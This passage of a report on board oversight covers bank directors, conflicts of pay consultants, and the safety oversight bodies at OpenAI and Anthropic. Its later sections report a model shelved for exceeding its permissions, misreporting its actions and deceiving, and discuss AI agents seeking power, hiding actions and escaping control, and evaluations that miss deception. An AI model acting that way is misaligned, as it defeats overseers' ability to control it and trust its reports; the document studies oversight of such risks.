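The list does not include a shortage of time. The directors received many papers, but these often obscured the main points, and some of the figures were a month or two out of date. With more time, the directors could have read more of these papers. A small staff working for the board could have asked, before the merger, how many of Britannia's commercial loans anyone had examined.

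Kelly had no doubt that an experienced banker in the chair would have had a much better chance of preventing or limiting some of the problems. Such a person might well have achieved more in 150 days a year than in 50, so the case doesn't prove that time is useless. But experienced directors did not always prevail. Both deputy chairs came to oppose a plan to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, another bank, but the negotiations continued. One of them told Kelly he had resigned over it.

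### Too many changes at once

British banks could have become safer since 2009 even if their boards had not improved. Regulators made all banks hold more capital, and a bank with more capital can survive mistakes its board misses. The Co-operative Bank's capital requirement rose from £1.9 billion in 2009 to £3.4 billion in January 2013, according to Kelly, although the later figure includes an extra buffer. Walker warned that better boards could not be relied on to restrain banks if governments again let them take short-term risks with very high borrowing.

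Outside directors also had more reason to fear personal penalties. Wiles reports in *PRA fines former NED for Individual Conduct Rule breaches* that the regulator fined George Hambro, a former outside director of Wyelands Bank, £72,000 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. A director worried about such a fine may work longer and ask harder questions, but she may also spend the extra time building a record to protect herself. If oversight improves, fear of a fine may explain more of the improvement than the extra hours do.

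The Co-operative Bank's recovery is just as hard to interpret. In 2015 the PRA censured the bank, which it would otherwise have fined about £120 million. The PRA said the bank began to deal properly with its weaknesses toward the end of 2013, after changes to its board and senior management. Richard Pym, an experienced banker, had become chair that June. But the bank was also in a capital crisis, and it came under new ownership in December. Nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to Pym's experience, let alone to the number of days he worked.

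Comparing different banks in the same year would remove the effect of rules that changed for all of them, but directors work longer when their bank is in trouble, as Walker found many had done during the crisis. The longest hours might therefore be at the banks in the most trouble, even if every extra hour helped.

### Measuring the effect of time

To tell whether more time improves oversight, researchers would need to know how many days each director actually worked and what she did on those days. A letter of appointment records only the time she agreed to give. A simple log could record visits to staff separately from reading, meetings and dealings with regulators. Such visits account for most of the extra time that private equity directors spend on their companies.

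Researchers would also need to measure what directors knew, as in the proposed trial of board staff. Whenever supervisors found a serious problem at a bank, they could help by asking its outside directors what they had already known about it.

Finally, some directors would have to gain time for a reason unrelated to the state of their bank. The European limit on board seats may have caused this in 2014. Suppose a director sat on five boards, including the bank's, gave each 25 days a year, and left one of the others so that she could stay at the bank. If she divided the freed 25 days equally among her four remaining boards, the bank would gain about six days, roughly the smallest increase Walker wanted.

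Researchers could compare significant banks where many directors had been over the limit with significant banks where few had. Both groups would have faced the same European capital rules, and including other European countries would give researchers many more banks to study than Britain alone. They would have to allow for directors who gave up their seat at the bank rather than one at another company, because a replacement brings different knowledge as well as different hours. They would also need the logs, since a director who gave up a seat might have spent the 25 days on something other than her remaining boards.

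## Do advisers hired by boards stay independent? The record of pay consultants

A board whose members can't work longer hours can hire an expert. The expert's independence depends on what she stands to gain by pleasing managers, and researchers have studied this more closely for pay consultants than for any other advisers to boards. About 90% of large American listed companies use a pay consultant, according to *Compensation Consultants* (Chacon, Gordon and Yore, 2025). Since late 2006, companies have had to name their consultants in the yearly filings that report the chief executive's pay, so anyone can compare a company's choice of consultant with what it pays its chief executive.

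Consultants recommend a chief executive's pay, usually by choosing a peer group of similar companies and looking at what they pay. Suppose the food manufacturer's consultant picks five companies that pay their chief executives $6 million, $7 million, $8 million, $9 million and $10 million. The median is $8 million, and the compensation committee offers that. If she replaced the two lowest-paying companies with ones that pay $11 million and $12 million, the median would be $10 million. Every figure would be accurate and every company might be a reasonable choice, so committee members without their own data would find it hard to object.

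Critics suspect pay consultants of two conflicts of interest. Consultants may sell other services, such as running the pension plan, to the managers whose pay is under review, and they also want to be hired again. Chacon and colleagues quote Warren Buffett, who asked in 2017 what consultant would ever get another assignment after recommending that a company put its chief executive's pay in the bottom quarter.

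Consultants also have reasons to be honest. Conyon (2011), in *Executive Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, points out that a consulting firm caught colluding with managers could lose its reputation and its other clients. A consultant's wish for repeat business, like a professional director's wish to keep her seat, is a problem only if managers control the decision.

### Millions of dollars for other work

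In 2007 Henry Waxman, who chaired the House oversight committee, asked six leading consulting firms for fee figures that companies did not have to publish. *Executive Pay* (2007), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, used these figures to study the 250 largest American companies. In 2006, 179 of these companies disclosed hiring at least one of the six firms for advice on pay, and 113 of them also paid the same firm for other work. On average, the consultants received $220,000 from each of these 113 clients for pay advice and $2.3 million for other work. Johnson & Johnson paid its consultant about $160,000 for pay advice and more than $11 million for other services.

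Only 33 of the 113 companies disclosed the other work in their filings, so shareholders could rarely have known about it. Thirty of the companies described the consultant as "independent," including the insurer MetLife, which paid its consultant more than $7 million for other services.

Four of the six firms sold other services, and they said their internal rules protected their advice. At Towers Perrin, for example, a consultant who advised a board on pay could not also manage the firm's overall relationship with the company. But committee staff found a Towers Perrin advertisement for a pay consultant whose listed duties included "cross selling" the firm's other services. Specialist firms, which advised only on pay and competed with the other four for clients, testified that in their experience such rules did not work, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Examines Executive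 Pay and Compensation Consultants*.

The staff's evidence that the conflict raised pay was much weaker. The 25 companies whose consultants earned the most from other work, relative to their fees for pay advice, paid their chief executives a median of $12.5 million, 67% more than the $7.5 million at companies without a conflicted consultant. The gap shrank to 16% when the staff included every company with a conflicted consultant. The staff acknowledged that the 25 companies tended to be larger, and larger companies pay more whoever advises them. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee objected in the *Minority Staff Response To the Majority Staff Report* that the study presumed boards and consultants were beholden to managers.

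### Did the other work raise pay?

Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Stephen Hillegeist made a more careful comparison of 755 companies that used consultants in 2006. They allowed for each company's size, growth prospects, profits and industry. They could not see the fees, so they used three indirect signs of a conflict:

- the company disclosed that its consultant did other work
- the company did not use either of the two large specialist firms, Frederic W. Cook and Pearl Meyer
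- the company bought a lot of other services from its auditor, which suggested that it tolerated conflicts among its advisers

None of the three was consistently associated with higher pay or a weaker link between pay and performance. Carter (2009) sent the study to the SEC and wrote in the accompanying letter that concerns about consultants' independence "may be overstated."

Murphy and Sandino (2010) reached a different result in *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants*, which covered 1,341 American and 124 Canadian companies. Chief executives in both countries earned more where the pay consultant also provided other services. In Canada, where companies had to publish the fees, pay was higher when the fees for other services were large relative to those for pay advice. But according to Conyon, the pay difference between companies with and without a conflicted consultant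 was no longer statistically significant when Murphy and Sandino compared closely matched companies. An earlier draft, using 938 American companies, had found no effect.

Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker (2012), in *Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels*, studied 2,110 companies and found no sign that using consultants who also offered other services led to higher chief executive pay. They also compared companies that used any consultant with companies that used none. In a 2008 draft with almost the same sample, clients of most consulting firms paid their chief executives 26% to 39% more than companies without a consultant, after allowing for size, performance, industry and the chief executive's experience.

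Armstrong and colleagues then tried to pair each client of a given consulting firm with a company that seemed about equally likely to hire that firm but had not. When they matched companies only on economic features, such as size and profits, those without a consultant still paid somewhat less. They calculated that a fairly weak unmeasured influence on the choice to hire a consultant could have produced this gap. When they also matched companies on governance, such as how many insiders and overcommitted directors sat on the board, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

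Much of the extra pay therefore seems to come from weak boards, which are more likely both to hire a consultant and to overpay. But chief executives with weak boards may also have been using consultants to justify high pay. In the 2008 draft, features of weak governance helped to explain pay at companies with a consultant but not at companies without one. Only about 275 companies had no consultant, however, so a link would be harder to detect among them. The head of one consulting firm, quoted in the draft, thought the usual failing was that a consultant "doesn't apply the brakes."

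### Why the studies disagree

Large companies need more help with services such as pensions, which some pay consultants also sell, and they tend to pay their chief executives more. High pay at a company that buys both services from one consultant is therefore not evidence by itself that the conflict of interest biased the advice. Researchers can match similar companies to account for this, but only on features they can measure, and company filings don't disclose a chief executive's private influence over the pay committee.

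The studies also differ in that Armstrong and colleagues mainly compared companies with and without consultants, while Carter and her colleagues compared clients of different kinds of consultant. The first comparison could show a large gap in pay even if banning consultants from selling other services to their clients would have no effect.

Poor data on conflicts could have hidden a real effect. Suppose a consultant's other work for a company raised pay by 10%, and researchers had identified conflicts among the 179 large companies from their public filings. They would have labeled 33 companies as conflicted and 146 as clean, although 80 of the 146 had the same conflict. Average pay in the "clean" group would be about 5.5% too high, and the researchers would find a gap of only about 4%, which they could easily mistake for chance. Carter and her colleagues acknowledged this kind of error. Their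 comparison with clients of the two specialists partly avoids it because those firms sold no other services, and that comparison also showed no effect.

Conflicts may also matter only at some companies. *Do Compensation Consultants Have Distinct Styles?* (2016) reports that a consultant's habits affected pay, sometimes with bad results, at companies where managers had more opportunity to serve themselves or the consultant had less reason to be objective. If so, an average over all companies would understate the danger at those with weak boards.

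### What companies did when they had to disclose the fees

The SEC proposed in 2009 that companies disclose what they paid their consultants. That September, representatives of the four large multi-service firms met one of its commissioners to discuss the plan. The papers they handed out included extracts from the two studies that had found no effect from other services. In *Proxy Disclosure and Solicitation Enhancements*, Kimpel (2009) attached these papers to a memo on the meeting.

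The SEC (2009) adopted the disclosure rule in December. From February 2010, a company that bought more than $120,000 of other services from its pay consultant had to disclose its fees for the pay advice and for the other services. A company whose consultant advised only on pay did not have to disclose its fees.

Nash (2007), in *Pay Pals Face Fresh Fire Concerning Conflicts; Congress May Seek SEC Action*, reported that some consultants thought disclosure could force multi-service firms to sell their pay businesses, or prompt partners to leave and start their own. *New Evidence on Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay* (Chu, Faasse and Rau, 2014) found that the largest multi-service firms did quickly spin off specialist firms, led by former senior partners. Specialists' share of the market rose from 47% to 62% in 2010 and reached 79% in 2012.

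Chu and colleagues found that companies that moved to a specialist pay consultant paid their chief executives 9.7% more than similar companies that stayed with a multi-service firm. If consultants' sale of other services had been the main reason for high pay, the companies that moved should have started paying less.

The likely explanation is that the rule changed which companies used which kind of consultant. Suppose one company had been using its consultant to justify high pay, while a second had been taking honest advice from a firm that also ran its pension plan. After 2010, the first company had reason to switch to a specialist, which would look independent and whose fee the company would not have to disclose. The second could disclose what it paid for both services without much embarrassment. The published version of the study, *Do compensation consultants enable higher CEO pay?* (2018),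 concludes that disclosure separated companies in roughly this way. It adds that not all multi-service consultants are conflicted and not all specialists protect shareholders.

After the rule change, managers were also more likely to hire their own consultant alongside the board's. Companies where only the board had a consultant paid their chief executives 12.9% less than similar companies where managers had one too. The second consultant may have argued successfully for higher pay, or chief executives powerful enough to bring in their own consultant may already have been paid more.

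### The wish to be hired again

A specialist still wants to keep its clients, and may depend on them more because it has nothing else to sell. Murphy and Sandino tested this second conflict by comparing executive pay at companies whose consultants worked for the board with pay at companies whose consultants worked for management. They expected pay to be lower where the consultants worked for the board, but in the United States it was higher, including among matched companies.

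Boards may have hired their own consultants to answer critics of pay that was already high. Directors may also find a high figure easier to accept from their own adviser than from the chief executive's. Roel Campos, then an SEC commissioner, warned in 2007 that even consultants who reported directly to the board could nearly always find highly paid executives to use as a comparison.

Lisa Goh and Aditi Gupta, whose work Conyon reviews, studied large British companies from 2002 to 2008 to see whether executives switched pay consultants to get more favorable advice. In the year of a switch, executives got bigger salary increases, and less of their pay was in shares. But their total pay rose no faster than at other companies, so the study gives only limited support to that idea.

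The American evidence is mixed. Chu and colleagues found that consultants were less likely to lose a client after the chief executive's pay rose, and concluded that consultants have a reason to recommend higher pay. But Chacon and colleagues found that boards were more likely to dismiss a consultant when the chief executive's pay had been well above what the researchers predicted for that company. They used 6,230 yearly observations of large and medium-sized companies from 2007 to 2014. More than one company in five changed consultants each year.

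Both findings can be true, because a chief executive can get a large raise without being overpaid. One who was earning too little, or whose company had grown, might still earn a normal amount after the raise. The board would then have no reason to dismiss the consultant who recommended the raise.

High pay and a consultant's dismissal might also have a common cause, such as a crisis at the company. To check this, Chacon and colleagues used changes in the local cost of living, which affect how much a chief executive should earn but are outside the company's control. They still found that consultants lost clients after excessive pay. When companies with an overpaid chief executive switched consultants, the chief executive's pay fell by $213,700, and the new consultants were less likely to add highly paid executives to the peer group. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since an exceptional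 year for pay is often followed by a more ordinary one.

The link between overpayment and dismissal was weaker where the chief executive was powerful or the board watched her less closely. The consultant's wish for repeat business therefore seems to benefit a strong board, but to benefit the chief executive when the board is weak. This weakens the case for using outside advice to fix weak boards, because they get the least from it.

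### Which safeguards the record supports

Giving the board the formal right to hire advisers does not ensure their independence. In a random sample of 247 companies from the study by Carter and her colleagues, 95% said the compensation committee had hired the consultant in 2006, when conflicts were widespread. Managers can still influence the choice. In 2009 the consulting firm Watson Wyatt drafted a model statement for a committee to explain how carefully it had chosen its consultant. In the statement, the committee said it had interviewed three candidates, all recommended by management.

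Directors who want an independent adviser should therefore find the candidates themselves and be the only people who can dismiss the adviser. The findings on dismissals are the best evidence for this, although they show that strong boards do better in general and do not test any single rule. In a case against Bank of America, a judge went further and suggested that the compensation committee, the SEC and the court choose the bank's pay consultant together, because the judge believed too many consultants had a skewed focus, according to *The Advisors' Blog* (2010).

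An adviser's independence depends less on who pays for the advice, since the company nearly always does, than on who controls the adviser's total income from the company. A committee that sets a $220,000 fee has little influence over a firm that earns $2.3 million from work commissioned by managers. Watson Wyatt's model statement had the committee approve every bill, including those for management's work. That would help, but no study cited here tests it, and managers would still judge the quality of the pension service.

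A bar on other work would be a simpler remedy, and some boards had imposed one before the SEC acted. Among companies that changed consultants in 2007 and gave a reason, 28% said they wanted one who advised only on pay. A bar is easy to adopt when plenty of specialists are available, and it removes an obvious reason to please managers. But the evidence that it lowers pay is poor. In the 2008 draft by Armstrong and colleagues, clients of the specialist Frederic W. Cook paid an average of $1.2 million more than companies with similar economic features, although that gap also disappeared after matching on governance. A bar is a sensible precaution, but it does not prove that an adviser is independent. Rule 10C-1 does not impose one and only requires committees to consider an adviser's other work.

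Disclosure had the clearest effect of any safeguard, because it reorganized the market within three years. But the rule was partial, so companies could avoid publishing fees by hiring a specialist, and managers could add a consultant of their own. A better rule would cover every pay adviser, whoever hired her, and every payment to her firm. It would also need enforcement, since congressional staff found that almost 100 large companies had apparently failed to name a pay consultant they used in 2006. Differences in how companies and consultants defined the work may explain some of these cases.

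Compulsory rotation has the least evidence behind it, mainly because hardly anyone has tried it. The HR Policy Association's *Guide to Consultant RFP* includes a 2023 survey in which most companies had no policy on rotating pay consultants, and it lists losing a shareholder vote on executive pay as a common reason to look for a new one. A fixed term would stop a consultant from softening her advice to keep the client, but it would also stop a strong board from rewarding good advice with another contract, the incentive that seems to have worked. As a compromise, a board could hire a consultant for several years and keep the sole power to renew her contract, once, after reviewing her record.

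### Advice that nobody can check against peers

All this evidence depends on a rough estimate of what a chief executive should earn. Thousands of companies publish what they pay their chief executives every year, and in the 2008 draft by Armstrong and colleagues, company size alone accounted for 58% of the variation in pay. Researchers, directors and shareholders can therefore estimate how far off a consultant's advice was. Across more than 20,000 individual director elections, Chacon and colleagues found that directors won more votes after replacing the pay consultant when the chief executive was overpaid.

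Even here the benchmark is imperfect. If every company aims to pay slightly more than the median of its peers, the median rises each year, and a consultant who has helped push up pay everywhere looks accurate. An unusually good chief executive may also look overpaid even if she is worth the money. Most studies of other services use data from 2006, before Congress gave shareholders regular advisory votes on pay, so consultants may behave differently now.

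Safety advice seldom has a benchmark of this kind. Suppose the food manufacturer's hygiene committee hires a laboratory that wants to keep the contract and so understates the problems at the worst plant. The committee has no other manufacturer's results for comparison, so it can't tell that the report is too favorable. If contamination at that plant has a 10% chance each year of causing an outbreak that investigators could trace, the laboratory has only a 27% chance of being exposed during a three-year contract. The directors might renew the contract in good faith, and the laboratory would learn that reassuring reports help it keep clients.

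Technical tests of AI models are often even harder to compare, because a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and developers may test for them differently. A board could create its own benchmark by paying a second laboratory to retest a few samples without telling the first laboratory which ones. Similarly, it could have another team repeat part of an AI evaluation. Both checks require direct access to the plant or the model, which pay consultants largely don't need because they work mostly from other companies' figures.

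## What the oversight bodies of OpenAI and Anthropic have now

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Each company has a separate body meant to protect that purpose. OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect some of the company's directors. Most of what either body knows about a new model comes from the people who built it, so the members of both bodies are in much the same position as the food manufacturer's directors.

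### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) started as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead it and make recommendations to the full board. One of them was the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he would help oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay launches until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

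The committee's power to act alone is less clear. According to The Decoder, the committee and the full board both hold the power to delay a release. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." A board or a chief executive might refuse such a request. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

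OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing its plans. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the business, OpenAI Group, and owns a large stake in it. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board but oversees safety and security across the whole organization. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and attends meetings of OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*.

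Kolter said the agreements with the two states largely confirmed the powers his committee already had. But they probably make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee, because OpenAI has discussed the committee's role with regulators rather than only setting it out in its own documents.

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He is close to the kind of industry expert that Pozen wanted on bank boards. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and he later evaluated advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation says he will keep his government post as a senior technical adviser, but will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and stop working on any model evaluations there.

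In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained his decision to join by citing the risk that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. His subjective estimate of this risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thought AI systems might fully automate AI research in several months to several years, and that progress could then become extremely fast. He also worried that training AI agents to maximize reward could teach them to seek power and hide their actions.

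Christiano did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Few new directors say anything like this about a company they are joining, and a board that appoints someone who does is probably not looking only for agreeable people. He added that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior they can verify. Outsiders can't easily judge the SSC by that standard, because they can't see what it asks for or whether it gets it.

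When OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, the company said it would retain security experts to support the committee's work, including two former US officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Their client was the company rather than the committee. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any advisers that the committee has hired directly since then.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The evaluations tested whether the model stayed within its permissions and whether it reported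 its own actions accurately.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive for OpenAI. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

The SSC's role in the cancellation is not publicly known. The committee may have demanded it, or managers may have cancelled the model themselves and told the committee afterward. Managers may also have acted first because they expected the committee to object, in which case the committee influenced the decision without any observable action.

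Either way, this was an easy case for an oversight body, because the company's own tests found the problem and its head of safety described it. The case would have been harder if managers had believed the model passed. If they had chosen an evaluation that missed the deception, or averaged the bad result with several good ones, a committee that relied on their briefing would have had no reason to ask for a delay.

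### Who elects Anthropic's directors

The LTBT's power comes from a special share in Anthropic, called Class T, which gives the trustees votes but no dividends or profits. When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, the share let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The board now has seven seats, and Anthropic describes the directors elected through Class T as a majority in its registration statement.

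That majority depends on one seat. The trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three more (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the shareholders' three seats through a single share called Class F. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control that committee.

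Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to delay a model and the founders want to release it. The trustees could replace their three directors with people who favor a delay, and the founders could fill three other seats with people who oppose one. The seventh director would then cast the deciding vote. If she sided with the founders, the trustees could not remove her without the nominating committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can't control directors' everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of them.

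Even before the listing, the trust's directors went more than four months without a majority on the board because a seat was empty. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

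Anthropic's non-founder employees also get a class of shares with voting rights on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust's choice of directors partly supports his point. In October, the directors it had elected were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan of the drug maker Novartis. They are the kind of experienced executives found on most large boards, and they would probably need help to notice a flaw in a model evaluation.

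### What the trust can do about a model's risks

The trust has other powers under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, and requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover what Anthropic's models can do, what harm they might cause and whether the benefits justify the risks.

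The company's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. In most cases the directors and trustees receive the report and the internal criticism after the two executives have approved the report. This partly answers Stokel-Walker's question about who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

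Anthropic's policy does not give the Responsible Scaling Officer the protection from dismissal that Walker wanted for a bank's chief risk officer.

The policy gives the trustees several ways to learn more or to intervene:

- Anthropic must brief them regularly on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses.
- They can require an outside review of a Risk Report, or of part of one.
- They must approve the outside reviewers whom the company selects.
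- They can rule that the published version of a report leaves out too much. Anthropic must then get an outside review if the report covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.
- They must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk.

The first three powers are recent, dating from a revision in April 2026.

The two executives can normally approve a Risk Report themselves, but the board and the trustees must both approve it too if a marginal risk argument plays a major role. Such an argument compares a company's models with everyone else's. For example, if Anthropic had a model that could help a small team build a biological weapon, and two competitors already sold equally dangerous models, Anthropic might argue that releasing its own would add very little to the danger.

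This approval is the nearest thing the trustees have to a veto, but to use it they would have to judge how dangerous competitors' models were and how well those competitors' safeguards worked, which is particularly hard for them. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy, when setting out other commitments that depend on competitors, that it will often lack enough information. Trustees without technical help would have little choice but to accept the company's estimate or reject it on instinct. The approval also applies to Risk Reports, which do not come out with each new model.

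Outside review gives them some of that help. A reviewer must know how safety evaluations can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and not depend entirely on work from AI developers. These conditions are stricter than the federal conditions for pay consultants. The reviewer gets a nearly complete report within a week of the board and trustees receiving theirs, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

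But by then the executives have usually made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trustees consider a report, but does not yet promise to. It expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, but the policy doesn't entitle reviewers to test the models or inspect the records behind the report. So a reviewer could find a weak argument in a Risk Report, but might easily fail to notice that the company had run a test badly.

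The trustees could also lose these powers if the policy changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. If the trustees objected, they would have to rely on the directors to vote the change down. Their right to elect directors is more secure because it is in the company's charter.

### Time, motive, information and staff

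The table compares the two bodies on the problems that weaken ordinary boards.

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Members have other work; hours not public | Most trustees have other jobs; hours not public |
| Motive | Their charity owns a large stake in the company | Trustees hold no shares |
| Information | Managers brief the committee on evaluations | Managers brief the trustees, who can require an outside review |
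| Staff and budget | Not public | Not public |
| Power over a release | Can delay it, or at least request a delay | Indirect, except where marginal risk is important |

Time may be the most serious problem at both companies. If the SSC has five members and each works 300 hours a year, as an ordinary American director does, together they work 1,500 hours, about three-quarters of a full-time job. OpenAI releases models quickly. Gangwar reports that it launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more models later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. A committee that met nine times a year, like a typical audit committee, would have had about one meeting in that period.

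Members could find it even harder to keep up if AI research is automated. Christiano thinks that six months of fully automated AI research might bring more progress in algorithms than nearly the whole past decade. A member working 300 hours a year would have 150 hours in those six months to understand that progress.

The trustees are busy too. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a large health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security research institute, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fourth trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to chair the Federal Reserve. None is known mainly for research on AI safety. One of the five places was still empty when Stubbs joined in October.

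Both bodies have weaker financial reasons to favor growth than a normal board does. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, so they lose no money from a delay. But Gilson and Kraakman's complaint about independent directors also applies to them, since nothing rewards them for working hard. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so in principle they could replace a colleague who never read the reports, though no one outside the trust can.

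A trustee might also hope for a job at Anthropic. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he had been lenient with the company as a trustee. But if trustees know they could later become executives, the rule against owning shares removes only part of the temptation to be lenient. A waiting period of a few years, like the one a company could impose on its board staff, would remove most of the rest.

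At OpenAI the financial interest belongs to the Foundation, which will have more to give away if OpenAI Group becomes more valuable. Its directors have reason to care about this even if they own no shares. An SSC member who asked for a long delay could be reducing the Foundation's budget for scientific research. This temptation is weaker than personal profit and may not affect someone as worried as Christiano, but people can rationalize bad decisions when they benefit a good cause.

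The SSC is strongest in expertise. Kolter and Christiano can both read a technical report critically. Shapira and Nili found that directors hesitate to question a board's only specialist, and having two reduces this danger because each can point out the other's mistakes. But neither has time to go through the underlying records of every evaluation, and the other members might now leave technical questions to these two.

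Neither body appears to have disclosed whether it has its own employees or budget. The agreement that governs the trust might show this, but loops noted in October that the agreement was not public and that the trust had no duty to file anything. Both bodies may have assistants whom nobody has mentioned. The companies could settle the question by publishing how many staff each body has and who can dismiss them.

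### Which remedies would fit

Gilson and Kraakman's plan depends on institutional investors choosing some of the directors, which they could hardly do at either company. OpenAI's Foundation has no shareholders to elect its board. At Anthropic, a candidate for an ordinary seat backed by every outside investor would get at most 49.9% of the votes and lose to the founders' candidate. Slate voting like Italy's would get her onto the board, but she would owe her seat to investors who want a good return.

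The LTBT already does part of the clearinghouse's job, because it picks directors, can remove them, and is supposed to consider the public interest. It could elect directors who know how to evaluate a model and would spend two or three days a week on the job. It would not need shareholder approval to do this, at least for the three seats it controls alone. Such directors would be hard to find, because many of the people who know the subject best work for Anthropic or its competitors. The same problem in banking led Pozen to recommend retired bankers, but there are few retired AI researchers.

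Board 3.0 is a poor fit because it pays directors in stock. Suppose a new director holds $5 million of Anthropic stock, and delaying a model for three months would cut the share price by 10%. She would lose $500,000 by voting for the delay. If the company released the model without the delay and it helped someone commit a serious crime, most of the harm would fall on strangers, and the share price might hardly move. Nursing homes owned by private equity had a similar imbalance, and more of their patients died. Stock would make her attentive, but mainly to growth, and it would undo Anthropic's effort to keep its trustees free of any financial interest.

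The analysts in Board 3.0 do not need stock, however, and a staff that served the existing members would not change voting rights at either company. Money is not the obstacle either, although engineers who can test AI models are expensive. Five engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $5 million a year, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, about 26,000 times as much. Computing power would add to the cost.

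The SSC could set up such a staff fairly easily. The Foundation is a separate charity that runs its own operations, so it could employ the analysts with its own funds. OpenAI Group's managers could not then cut their salaries or offer them promotion in return for a lenient report, though they could still try to hire them. Christiano and Kolter would know whom to recruit and what to ask them to do. The analysts would also give the committee much more than 1,500 hours a year, which would help because the committee lacks time more than expertise.

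A staff for the trust would be harder to arrange. The trust's share pays no dividends, so the money would have to come from Anthropic or a donor. Anthropic could commit a fixed budget for several years so that managers could not cut it after an unwelcome report. Delaware law gives directors a right to inspect company records for purposes related to their work, but the trustees are not directors and see mostly what the Responsible Scaling Policy and the charter entitle them to. A staff working for the directors whom the trust elects might therefore get better access than one working for the trust.

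A standing adviser would be the smallest change for Anthropic, because the policy already allows outside reviews. The trustees now have to decide that a particular report needs one, and they have little reason to do so when the report is reassuring. BP's board made a similar mistake when it chose an expert based on a problem it already knew about, hiring a refinery specialist because a refinery had exploded. If an adviser read every Risk Report for three years, the trustees would not have to guess which ones needed review, and the adviser could compare each report with the last.

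The trustees should also find the adviser themselves. Under the policy, Anthropic selects reviewers and the trust approves them, so the trustees can reject a bad candidate but may never hear about a better one the company left out. Formal control over hiring did little to keep pay consultants free of conflicts. If the trustees ran the search, set the fee and alone decided whether to renew the contract, the adviser would have no reason to please anyone else at Anthropic.

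## Could a board staff check a frontier developer's safety evaluations?

OpenAI's SSC and Anthropic's trustees can ask hard questions about a new model, but most of the answers come from the people who built it. A board staff could check those answers by reading the company's safety report, examining the raw test results or running new tests.

### Reading, re-examining and retesting

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that, according to its safety report, deceived the user in 10 of 10,000 test conversations. Board staff who only read the report could still notice that every test conversation was short, although customers will leave the model working alone for days. They could also read the criticism that the writers' colleagues made of the draft, and ask the writers why they rejected it.

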